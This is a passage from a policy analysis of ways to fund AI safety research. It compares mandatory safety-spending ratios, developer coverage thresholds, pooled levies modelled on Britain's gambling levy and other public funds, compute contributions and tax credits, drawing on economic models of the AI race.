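A safety spending ratio leaves each lab free to choose its speed. When Gan requires all three labs in his model to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. His equations imply that it would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. The increase in capability research therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction in risk.

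This offset occurs because a lab in the model slows down only while the delay removes enough danger. Better safety methods leave less danger to remove, so each month of waiting is less worthwhile. Builders who feel better protected may take more chances for a similar reason. Gan finds the same pattern when safety research becomes more productive without extra compute. The faster race then cancels 26 to 34% of the gain.

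The jump to 75% is probably too large, because it leaves no compute for customers. This doesn't affect labs in the model, which earn nothing from customers during the race, but real developers need the revenue. Gan also fixes safety's share of all compute, so a lab can expand capability research without adding any safety research. If the ratio applied only to research compute, the lab would have to expand both, which would make speeding up more expensive.

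Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about safety progress. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g. There is no risk of disaster until one firm's capabilities exceed the threshold, and then both firms face it. Each firm's profits grow with its own capabilities at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

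In the simplest version, the risk above the threshold is constant. If that risk is at most (1 − g)α, always racing is a stable outcome, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. The firms can sustain a safe pace if the risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Between these two values, both outcomes are possible.

Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 5%, and the yearly risk above the threshold is 2.2%. If safety advances at half of full speed, the firms can keep to the safe pace only if that risk is at least 2.5%, so they race. If safety advances at 80% of full speed, the highest risk at which always racing is stable falls to 2%, below the assumed 2.2%, so the firms can keep to the safe pace. Faster safety progress helps because firms that stay at the threshold give up less growth.

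The two models differ mainly because Fudenberg and Koh assume a level of capability at which the danger is zero, while in Gan's model safety research only makes the danger smaller. If developers could show that a model was safe up to a known limit, faster safety research might persuade them to stay within it. Without such a limit, they may respond to faster safety research by speeding up. Neither model tests a legal spending minimum in a market where labs also need customers, so a legislature shouldn't rely on a ratio to slow the race.

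Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most capable models before release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. A spending report would not reveal such a model. The law would have to separately require firms to disclose their internal capabilities to the regulator.

### How many labs compete, and which of them get help

A costly rule may also reduce the number of competitors, and race models suggest that this could make the race safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the danger rises. If there are enough firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a rival's catastrophe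 would hurt them anyway.

In Gan's model, two labs put 11% of their compute into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs, the share rises to 50% and the chance of catastrophe to 75%. With four, they rise to 95% and 81%. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger of its own at a given speed. If every lab does add its own danger, labs may individually slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

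This is a poor reason to make the rule expensive for small firms, because the models describe labs that could win the race, and a company far behind the leaders may add little pressure. Competition elsewhere in the market can also increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on another firm's AI model and bear costs when that model is unsafe, and finds that competition among them generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, but that too few firms may enter if each waits to learn from the others' experiments.

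A rule that costs some labs more than others has further effects, which Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, explored by changing the price of compute. Each lab in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ), where p = B × Xₚ^β

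Xₛ and Xₚ are the compute it uses for safety and performance, and A and B measure how productively it uses them. The exponents α and β (unrelated to the profit rates above) determine how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. The labs buy less of everything, and under that condition the drop in performance improves safety more than the drop in safety research reduces it.

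The same condition implies that if powerful models are much harder to make safe, no fixed ratio will stop the danger from rising as budgets grow. Suppose α and β are both one half, and a lab quadruples its spending on both safety and performance, which leaves its ratio unchanged. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster halve, perhaps from 9 to 1 (a 90% chance) to 4.5 to 1 (82%). If θ is one half, they improve from 9 to 1 to about 12.7 to 1 (93%).

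Jensen and colleagues also found that when safety conflicts strongly with performance, a moderate discount for one lab lowers overall safety. A very large discount raises it, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can concentrate on safety. Helping a lab that is only slightly more worried about safety than its rival also often lowers overall safety, since the rival may cut corners to keep up. These patterns come from numerical tests, not proofs, and labs in the model cannot enter or leave the race.

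An exemption from the ratio is similar to a discount for the exempt company. Exempting a small company far behind the leaders is unlikely to change how the leaders behave, but exempting the second-best lab could help it catch up with the best one, and both might then cut corners on safety.

### The same share at a large and a small lab

One third of a research budget pays for very different programmes at different companies. In this comparison, a safety researcher costs $2 million a year including compute, and each company spends $10 million to keep the required records and pass the audit.

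| | Large lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $12bn | $300m |
| One third for safety | $4bn | $100m |
| Researchers this could support | 2,000 | 50 |
| Records and audit | $10m | $10m |
| Records and audit as a share of research budget | 0.08% | 3.3% |

The large lab's audit would cost more because it has more projects to check. But both companies need a system for classifying jobs, a way of dividing shared costs and someone to deal with the auditors. The large lab's budget is forty times as big, so the small lab pays a larger share of its budget unless the large lab's records and audit cost at least forty times as much.

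Some safety work also has a minimum cost. An experiment that requires training a $150 million model would use about 4% of the large lab's safety money, but the small lab, with $100 million for safety, could not afford it. The small lab might spend its money repeating work others have already done, which is one reason to let companies pool the money.

The ratio also raises the cost of entry. A start-up that wants to do $200 million of capability research, and would have spent 7.5% of its budget on safety anyway, needs to raise about $216 million without the law and $300 million with it, an increase of 39%. An established lab faces the same percentage increase for a given amount of capability research, but it can pay with customer revenue or move money from existing projects, while the start-up has to persuade investors.

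Small labs may still deserve a lower ratio because most of them do not build the most dangerous models, which is a better reason than cost. A small lab should therefore lose its exemption if outside tests find that its models have highly dangerous capabilities.

### Which developers to cover

A law's coverage can depend on a developer's compute, revenue or research spending. California's 2025 act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

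The next table applies three possible thresholds to four invented developers. Only the first two have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Developer | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500m revenue | Over $500m research |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $12bn lab | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with $2bn of research and no product | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| Supermarket chain that spends $50m adapting small models | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
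| Lab that spends $300m imitating a leading model | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A revenue threshold is easy to check but performs worst here, because revenue is a better guide to a company's ability to pay than to how dangerous it is. The threshold covers a supermarket with high revenue and leaves out a start-up that could be training one of the world's most powerful models.

Compute tracks danger more closely, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure for rented chips. But a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. If training methods become 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues report, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations next year and 1.6 × 10²⁵ the year after. The last developer in the table avoids the threshold through distillation, training its model on a stronger model's answers.

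Research spending is the best threshold for a spending ratio, because the law already has to define and audit it. But the regulator may not know that a private company has passed the threshold until the company reports it. The law could therefore use compute to decide which companies must report and research spending to decide which must meet the ratio. Both should be measured across the whole corporate group, so that a lab cannot become exempt by splitting into smaller companies.

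The quota should also phase in as a lab's budget grows. If a one-third ratio applied to the entire budget of any lab above $500 million, a lab that grew from $499 million to $501 million would go from having no required safety spending to having to spend $167 million. With tax-style brackets, the requirement might be nothing on the first $500 million, 10% of the next $1.5 billion and one third of anything more. The same lab would then have to spend $100,000, and the $12 billion lab about $3.5 billion, or 29% of its budget. These rates would rise with a lab's budget, whereas the revenue-based rates for China's safety funds mostly fall as firms grow.

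### Rivals in China

The most common objection to any national rule is that foreign developers would ignore it and overtake those who comply. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

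A spending ratio would slow a lab much less than stopping would. Raising the hypothetical lab's safety spending to one third, entirely at the expense of other research, would cut its capability spending by 28%. Under Gan's assumptions about research speed, 18 months of progress would take about 20 months. That delay would substantially reduce a lead of four to eight months but not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project's full proposal, with 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, would slow progress far more. If capability research fell from 50% of compute to an effective 10%, counting spillover, the same 18 months of progress would take about 28 months.

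The project also points out that American labs cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If China can steal a powerful model soon after an American lab builds it, going faster does not preserve the American lead, and time spent improving security might increase it. The government could also relax the rule if China came close to taking the lead. However, the one-year figure is a judgement by forecasters who favour slowing down, and it would be too high if Chinese labs depended less on American work than the forecasters believe.

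Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. A legislature could adopt a modest ratio without deciding whether they are right, but it would have to take a position before adopting one that would delay developers by a year.

### Relocation, open weights and prices

A lab might move its research abroad to avoid the quota. The law can discourage this by applying to any developer that sells in the country and counting research across the whole group, wherever it takes place. To avoid the quota, the lab would then have to give up the market as well. A lab whose customers there bring in $5 billion a year, after the cost of serving them, would not leave to avoid $3.1 billion of extra safety spending, but it probably would if they brought in $500 million. Such a rule could therefore work for the United States or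 the EU, while a small country would need to act with others. Any regulator would also need access to records abroad, and could refuse to count safety spending that its auditors cannot check.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, object to a quota for different reasons. They earn little from each user, so they have less revenue to pay for it, and they cannot monitor how people use their models. A threshold based on research spending would exempt most of them, along with people who adapt their models at low cost. It should not exempt a company that spends billions on training and then gives the model away, since users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards.

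Openness could reduce the pressure to race, but releasing a model's weights is not enough, because a company can still keep its training methods secret. In Gan's model, if every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, labs slow to the pace they would choose jointly, because nobody can get ahead. Full publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A national law cannot stop a country's citizens from downloading a model released by a foreign developer that faces no safety quota.

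Whether the quota raises prices for customers depends on where the lab finds the resources. Anthropic stated in its registration documents that demand for compute has historically exceeded what it had available, as Gan notes in his single-lab study. A company in that position can already charge what customers are willing to pay, so a larger safety budget would not by itself let it charge more. Prices would rise if it moved chips from customers to safety research, because it would have less service to sell. A ratio based on the research budget makes that less likely, because it encourages labs to cut other research instead.

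## Paying into a common safety fund instead

Under a pooled levy, each developer would pay a set percentage of its research budget into a common fund, which would pay other people to do safety research. Small labs could together pay for a large safety experiment that none of them could afford alone. The state would no longer have to judge which of a developer's projects count as safety work, but it would have to find someone who could spend the money well.

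If five labs each had a research budget of $12 billion, a 2% levy would cost each of them $240 million and raise $1.2 billion a year. The whole fund would be much smaller than the $4 billion each lab would have to spend under a one-third ratio, and tiny compared with the 1% of GDP that Jones's model supports.

### One payment to check

The regulator would still have to define and audit the research budget, but developers would gain much less by shrinking it. If a lab reclassified $1 billion of research as product development, a one-third quota would fall by $333 million and a 2% levy by only $20 million. The lab also could not reduce its levy by relabelling office costs as safety research.

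However, a levy does not restrict how a lab spends the other 98% of its budget. The hypothetical lab could pay its $240 million by cutting its own safety research from $0.9 billion to $0.66 billion, in which case total safety spending would not rise. To discourage this, a levy law should keep the requirement that labs publish their in-house safety spending and explain any large fall.

### Britain's gambling levy

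In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling companies' voluntary donations with a levy. Their licences had already required them to give something each year to bodies that study, prevent or treat gambling harm, but the regulator, the Gambling Commission, had no power to set the amount. *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) complained that many companies did not pay their fair share. It also noted a perception that the industry influenced how recipients used the money. GambleAware, the charity that distributed much of the money, consistently rejected that criticism, according to SBC News (2025).

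Online gambling operators now pay 1.1% of the previous year's gross gambling yield, which is stakes minus winnings. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and some other businesses as little as 0.1%, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. The government charges online operators more partly because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling. An AI levy could set a higher rate for developers of the most dangerous models.

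The UK Gambling Commission invoices companies for the levy each September. Payment is due by 1 October, and a company that does not pay can lose its licence, according to Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September* (2025). American AI developers have no operating licence, so Congress would need another sanction, perhaps treating an unpaid levy as unpaid tax.

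Britain's gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the £90–100 million the government had wanted. The government based that target on the cost of comparable health services because it had too little evidence to estimate how much a particular project would reduce harm. Anyone setting the rate of an AI levy would have the same difficulty.

Half the money from the gambling levy goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, through the health service, other public bodies, and the Scottish and Welsh governments. The industry has no say in how they spend it, according to Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*.

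These bodies took longer to spend the money than the Commission took to collect it. Companies had to pay by October 2025, but charities in England could not get prevention grants until April 2026, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025). Late decisions left some charities at risk of a funding gap, so the government quickly set up a separate fund to support them for three months, described in Civil Society's *Short-term fund ‘rapidly’ set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026). GamCare, the largest frontline charity, kept a £16 million reserve to protect its services, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026).

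GambleAware closed at the end of March 2026. Its chief executive warned MPs that nobody would lead the new system and that the government had not published a national strategy (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from Anna Hargrave, Chief Executive, GambleAware*, 2026). She was defending an organization that the levy had replaced, but the government's emergency fund supports her complaint about delays.

Public control did not end the arguments about favouritism either. *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion article in LabourList, complained that officials had rejected newer, independent charities on unspecified grounds while approving older ones with healthy reserves built up from industry money. A rule that favours applicants with sound finances could have that effect unintentionally. According to Tupikova's *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* (2026),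 the prevention fund has since grown to 40 named recipients, including seven that officials added on 6 November.

It is too early to know whether the levy has reduced gambling harm. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research share at £22.1 million for 2025–26. That money has so far paid for a national research centre, 19 research partnerships, 32 quick reviews of existing evidence and four policy fellows. The government plans its first formal review by 2030. An AI law could avoid at least the transition problems by appointing the grant-makers and opening applications before the first payments are due.

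### Funds that save their money

The EU's Single Resolution Fund holds the money it collects in reserve. A&O Shearman's *SRB will not impose SRF levies on banks for 2026* (2026) explains that authorities can use the fund to deal with a failing bank, but only after other options, such as making the bank's owners and creditors bear the losses.

Banks in 21 countries paid into the fund for eight years, until it reached 1% of covered deposits, the deposits that a guarantee scheme protects. They paid €11.3 billion in 2023, which was expected to bring the total to about €77.6 billion, according to the Single Resolution Board's *2023 marks end of ‘build-up’ phase of SRF* (2023). The fund had more than €81 billion by the end of 2025, so the Single Resolution Board (2026) expects banks to pay nothing for the third year in a row. It will check the target again in early 2027.

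A savings target like this would suit a fund for the victims of an AI disaster, which has to be built up before the disaster happens. It would be a mistake for a research fund, because unspent research money protects nobody. One levy could not easily finance both funds. At $1.2 billion a year, and without interest, it would take more than a century to save $125 billion, the figure Friedman cites for the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

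The US Nuclear Waste Fund is a warning about saving by accident. Congress created it to pay for the permanent disposal of spent nuclear fuel, and from 1983 power companies paid in a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold. The government still has no permanent place to put the fuel. These are the totals in the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*:

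| 1983 to September 2025 | $bn |
|---|---|
| Paid by nuclear power companies | 21.8 |
| Interest and other revenue | 37.3 |
| Paid for defence waste | 3.8 |
| Spent | 11.5 |
| Balance | 51.4 |

Nearly two thirds of the spending went on work towards a first repository, including the planned site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In the 2025 financial year the fund took in $1.9 billion of interest and other revenue, while the whole waste programme spent $22 million.

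The Department of Energy stopped charging its nuclear waste fee in May 2014. *DOE Can't Collect Fees for Not Managing Nuclear Waste* (Tubb, 2014) described the fee as payment for a "nonexistent" programme. The Nuclear Waste Fund had $39.8 billion that year, according to *Nuclear Waste Fund at Approximately $40B, DOE IG Audit Says* (Dillon, 2014). It has since gained almost $12 billion, mostly from interest.

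Power companies also sued the government for failing to take the fuel, and won. Taxpayers now face a liability of $44.5 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure*, which takes the figure from an official audit. (The foundation, a conservative think tank, has long campaigned against the programme.)

A fund that does almost nothing can still pass an ordinary audit, because financial auditors check whether its accounts are accurate. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) reports that the fund's accounts were fair but that controls over who could use its computer systems were weak.

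An AI research fund would be less likely to stall than a fund tied to one unpopular site, because it could support hundreds of projects. But it could still be delayed for years if Congress had to approve its spending. The law could let the fund make grants without an annual vote, and could redirect any money left uncommitted after two years to another grant-maker. Cancelling the levy when unspent money built up would be worse, because developers would then gain by obstructing the fund.

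### The funds that already exist

AI developers already give some money to outside safety researchers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with those companies and several philanthropists. The fund had just over $10 million and chose its most recent projects from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

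The Alignment Project is larger. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs it with money from several governments, companies and charities, and offers grants of up to £1 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

| Source | Amount |
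|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, in total | Just over $10 million |
| Alignment Project, in total | $36.3 million |
| OpenAI's part of the Alignment Project | $7.5 million |
| 2% levy on one $12bn lab, each year | $240 million |
| 2% levy on five such labs, each year | $1,200 million |

GovCon Exec (2026) gives the Alignment Project's total in dollars. Philanthropists and governments also make grants directly, outside these two funds, but one year of the levy would raise about 26 times as much as the two funds combined.

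The field might struggle to use that much. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for its first round and funded 60 (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). If the full £27 million ($36.3 million) went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about $605,000. Funding 800 applications at that average would cost $484 million, or 40% of one year's levy, and some of the applications were presumably weak.

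More money would attract more applicants, but researchers take years to train. A levy could start at 0.2%, which would raise $120 million a year from the five labs, and increase as the number of good proposals grew. The fund could also pay for training, shared laboratories and experiments too expensive for any current grant.

Both funds show how voluntary funding can raise doubts about independence. An outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, first ran the AI Safety Fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. An industry body now runs a fund whose purposes include independent tests of its members' models. Researchers who hope for another grant may be reluctant to embarrass those members, though this arrangement does not show that the Forum has influenced any result.

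The Alignment Project is better protected because a public body oversees the choice of projects. Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its contribution would not affect that choice. But the company supplied about a fifth of the money and can stop giving. A compulsory levy would remove that leverage, because a developer would owe the same amount however harshly a grant recipient criticized it.

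### Independence and access

Outside researchers can publish a study that a developer might shelve for making its product look bad, and they can choose problems that have no commercial use. But Haykel argues for encouraging research at the leading developers because they have the money, the expertise and the most access to the newest technology.

How much access matters depends on the research. According to Griffin, the Alignment Project's grants cover mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, and much of that work doesn't require access to a secret model. Researchers can also download open-weight models and study their insides.

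Outside researchers supported by a common fund cannot study how an unreleased model behaves inside its developer's systems, or run randomized training experiments on copies of a frontier model, unless the developer lets them. If they could study only older or weaker models, the fund might pay for a lot of careful work on dangers that matter less than the newest ones.

A levy law could therefore require developers to give a few of the fund's researchers the same employee-level access that the AI Futures Project proposes for auditors. The regulator should choose these researchers, because a researcher who needs the developer's permission to return next year has a reason to be lenient. The developer could ask to remove trade secrets and dangerous details before publication, but someone else should settle disputes within a fixed time.

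### Paying in compute

An average Alignment Project grant would cover less than 1% of a $150 million training run. The project gives its researchers compute as well as money, and a levy could provide both on a larger scale if developers were allowed to pay part of it in chip time.

If labs could pay the levy in chip time instead of cash, the law would have to set the value of that time. Suppose the fund could rent chips for $2 an hour, but a lab valued its own at $4. The lab could settle its $240 million levy with 60 million chip-hours, although the fund could have rented 120 million with the cash. The lab should get credit only for what the fund would otherwise have paid to rent equally good chips.

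Developers would also prefer to contribute time on old chips or when demand is low, and the owner of the chips might be able to see what the researchers were doing. A team looking for embarrassing flaws in a lab's model should not have to use that lab's computers. The fund, not the developer, should therefore decide how much compute to accept and who gets it. The fund would still need plenty of cash for salaries.

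### Combining a fund with a quota

A legislature could keep the safety spending ratio and let developers meet some or all of it by donating compute, as the AI Futures Project suggests. If the hypothetical lab donated the project's full 25% quota, outside nonprofits would receive $4.5 billion of compute a year, more than 120 times the Alignment Project's whole fund. They could not use most of it without hiring many more people.

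The lab might also choose nonprofits that were unlikely to criticize it. Giving the compute to a common fund would prevent that, and the fund could refuse any compute its researchers couldn't use. The lab would then have to do the rest of the work itself.

If developers paid only when they missed their quotas, the fund's income would be erratic. Five labs might each owe $250 million one year and nothing the next. Researchers could not hire a team for a five-year project with such uncertain funding. The fund could spread the $1.25 billion over five years, but a small permanent levy would give it a steadier income. With a levy, outside research would also not depend on developers breaking the rule.

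Another option is to let developers deduct what they spend on their own safety work from the levy. A lab that owed $240 million could then avoid paying anything by claiming $240 million of qualifying research, and the hypothetical lab already does that much. The fund might receive nothing, and auditors would again have to decide what counts as safety work.

### A tax credit for safety work

A tax credit has the same classification problem, and taxpayers bear the cost. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* lists eight kinds of research that would qualify for the group's 25% credit:

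- AI governance
- AI security
- AI safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
- bias and fairness
- alignment
- transparency
- data privacy
- collaboration between people and AI

The last category includes research on "effective human-AI interaction", which could cover much of the work on an ordinary coding assistant. The Treasury and the tax authorities would write the detailed definitions and could consult other agencies, including the one that sets technical standards.

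If the credit came straight off a developer's tax bill, the hypothetical lab's $0.9 billion of dedicated safety research would earn it $225 million. If the tax authorities also accepted its $0.5 billion of information security and $0.6 billion of safety-related training, the credit would rise to $500 million without any change in the lab's work.

The condition that spending must rise each year does not solve this. In Haykel's example, the credit covers all qualifying research, including what the developer was already doing. A lab that raised its spending from $900 million to $901 million would get a credit of about $225 million for an extra $1 million of research, while a lab that stayed at $900 million would get nothing. This would tempt developers to relabel costs, as China's tax break did. If the credit covered only the increase, the first lab would get $250,000.

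Some developers also make losses, so they have no income tax to reduce. Haykel suggests that the government could pay them the credits in cash, making the credits refundable, or let them sell the credits to other companies. Either change would make the scheme useful to a start-up, but would also let a developer with no profits collect money for relabelled work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would end the credit after ten years unless Congress renewed it, partly so that Congress could review whether it worked. Ten years is a long time to subsidize research that developers may soon have commercial reasons to fund. Congress could avoid most of the classification by limiting the credit to voluntary payments into the common fund beyond the required levy, because the tax authorities would then need to see only a receipt.
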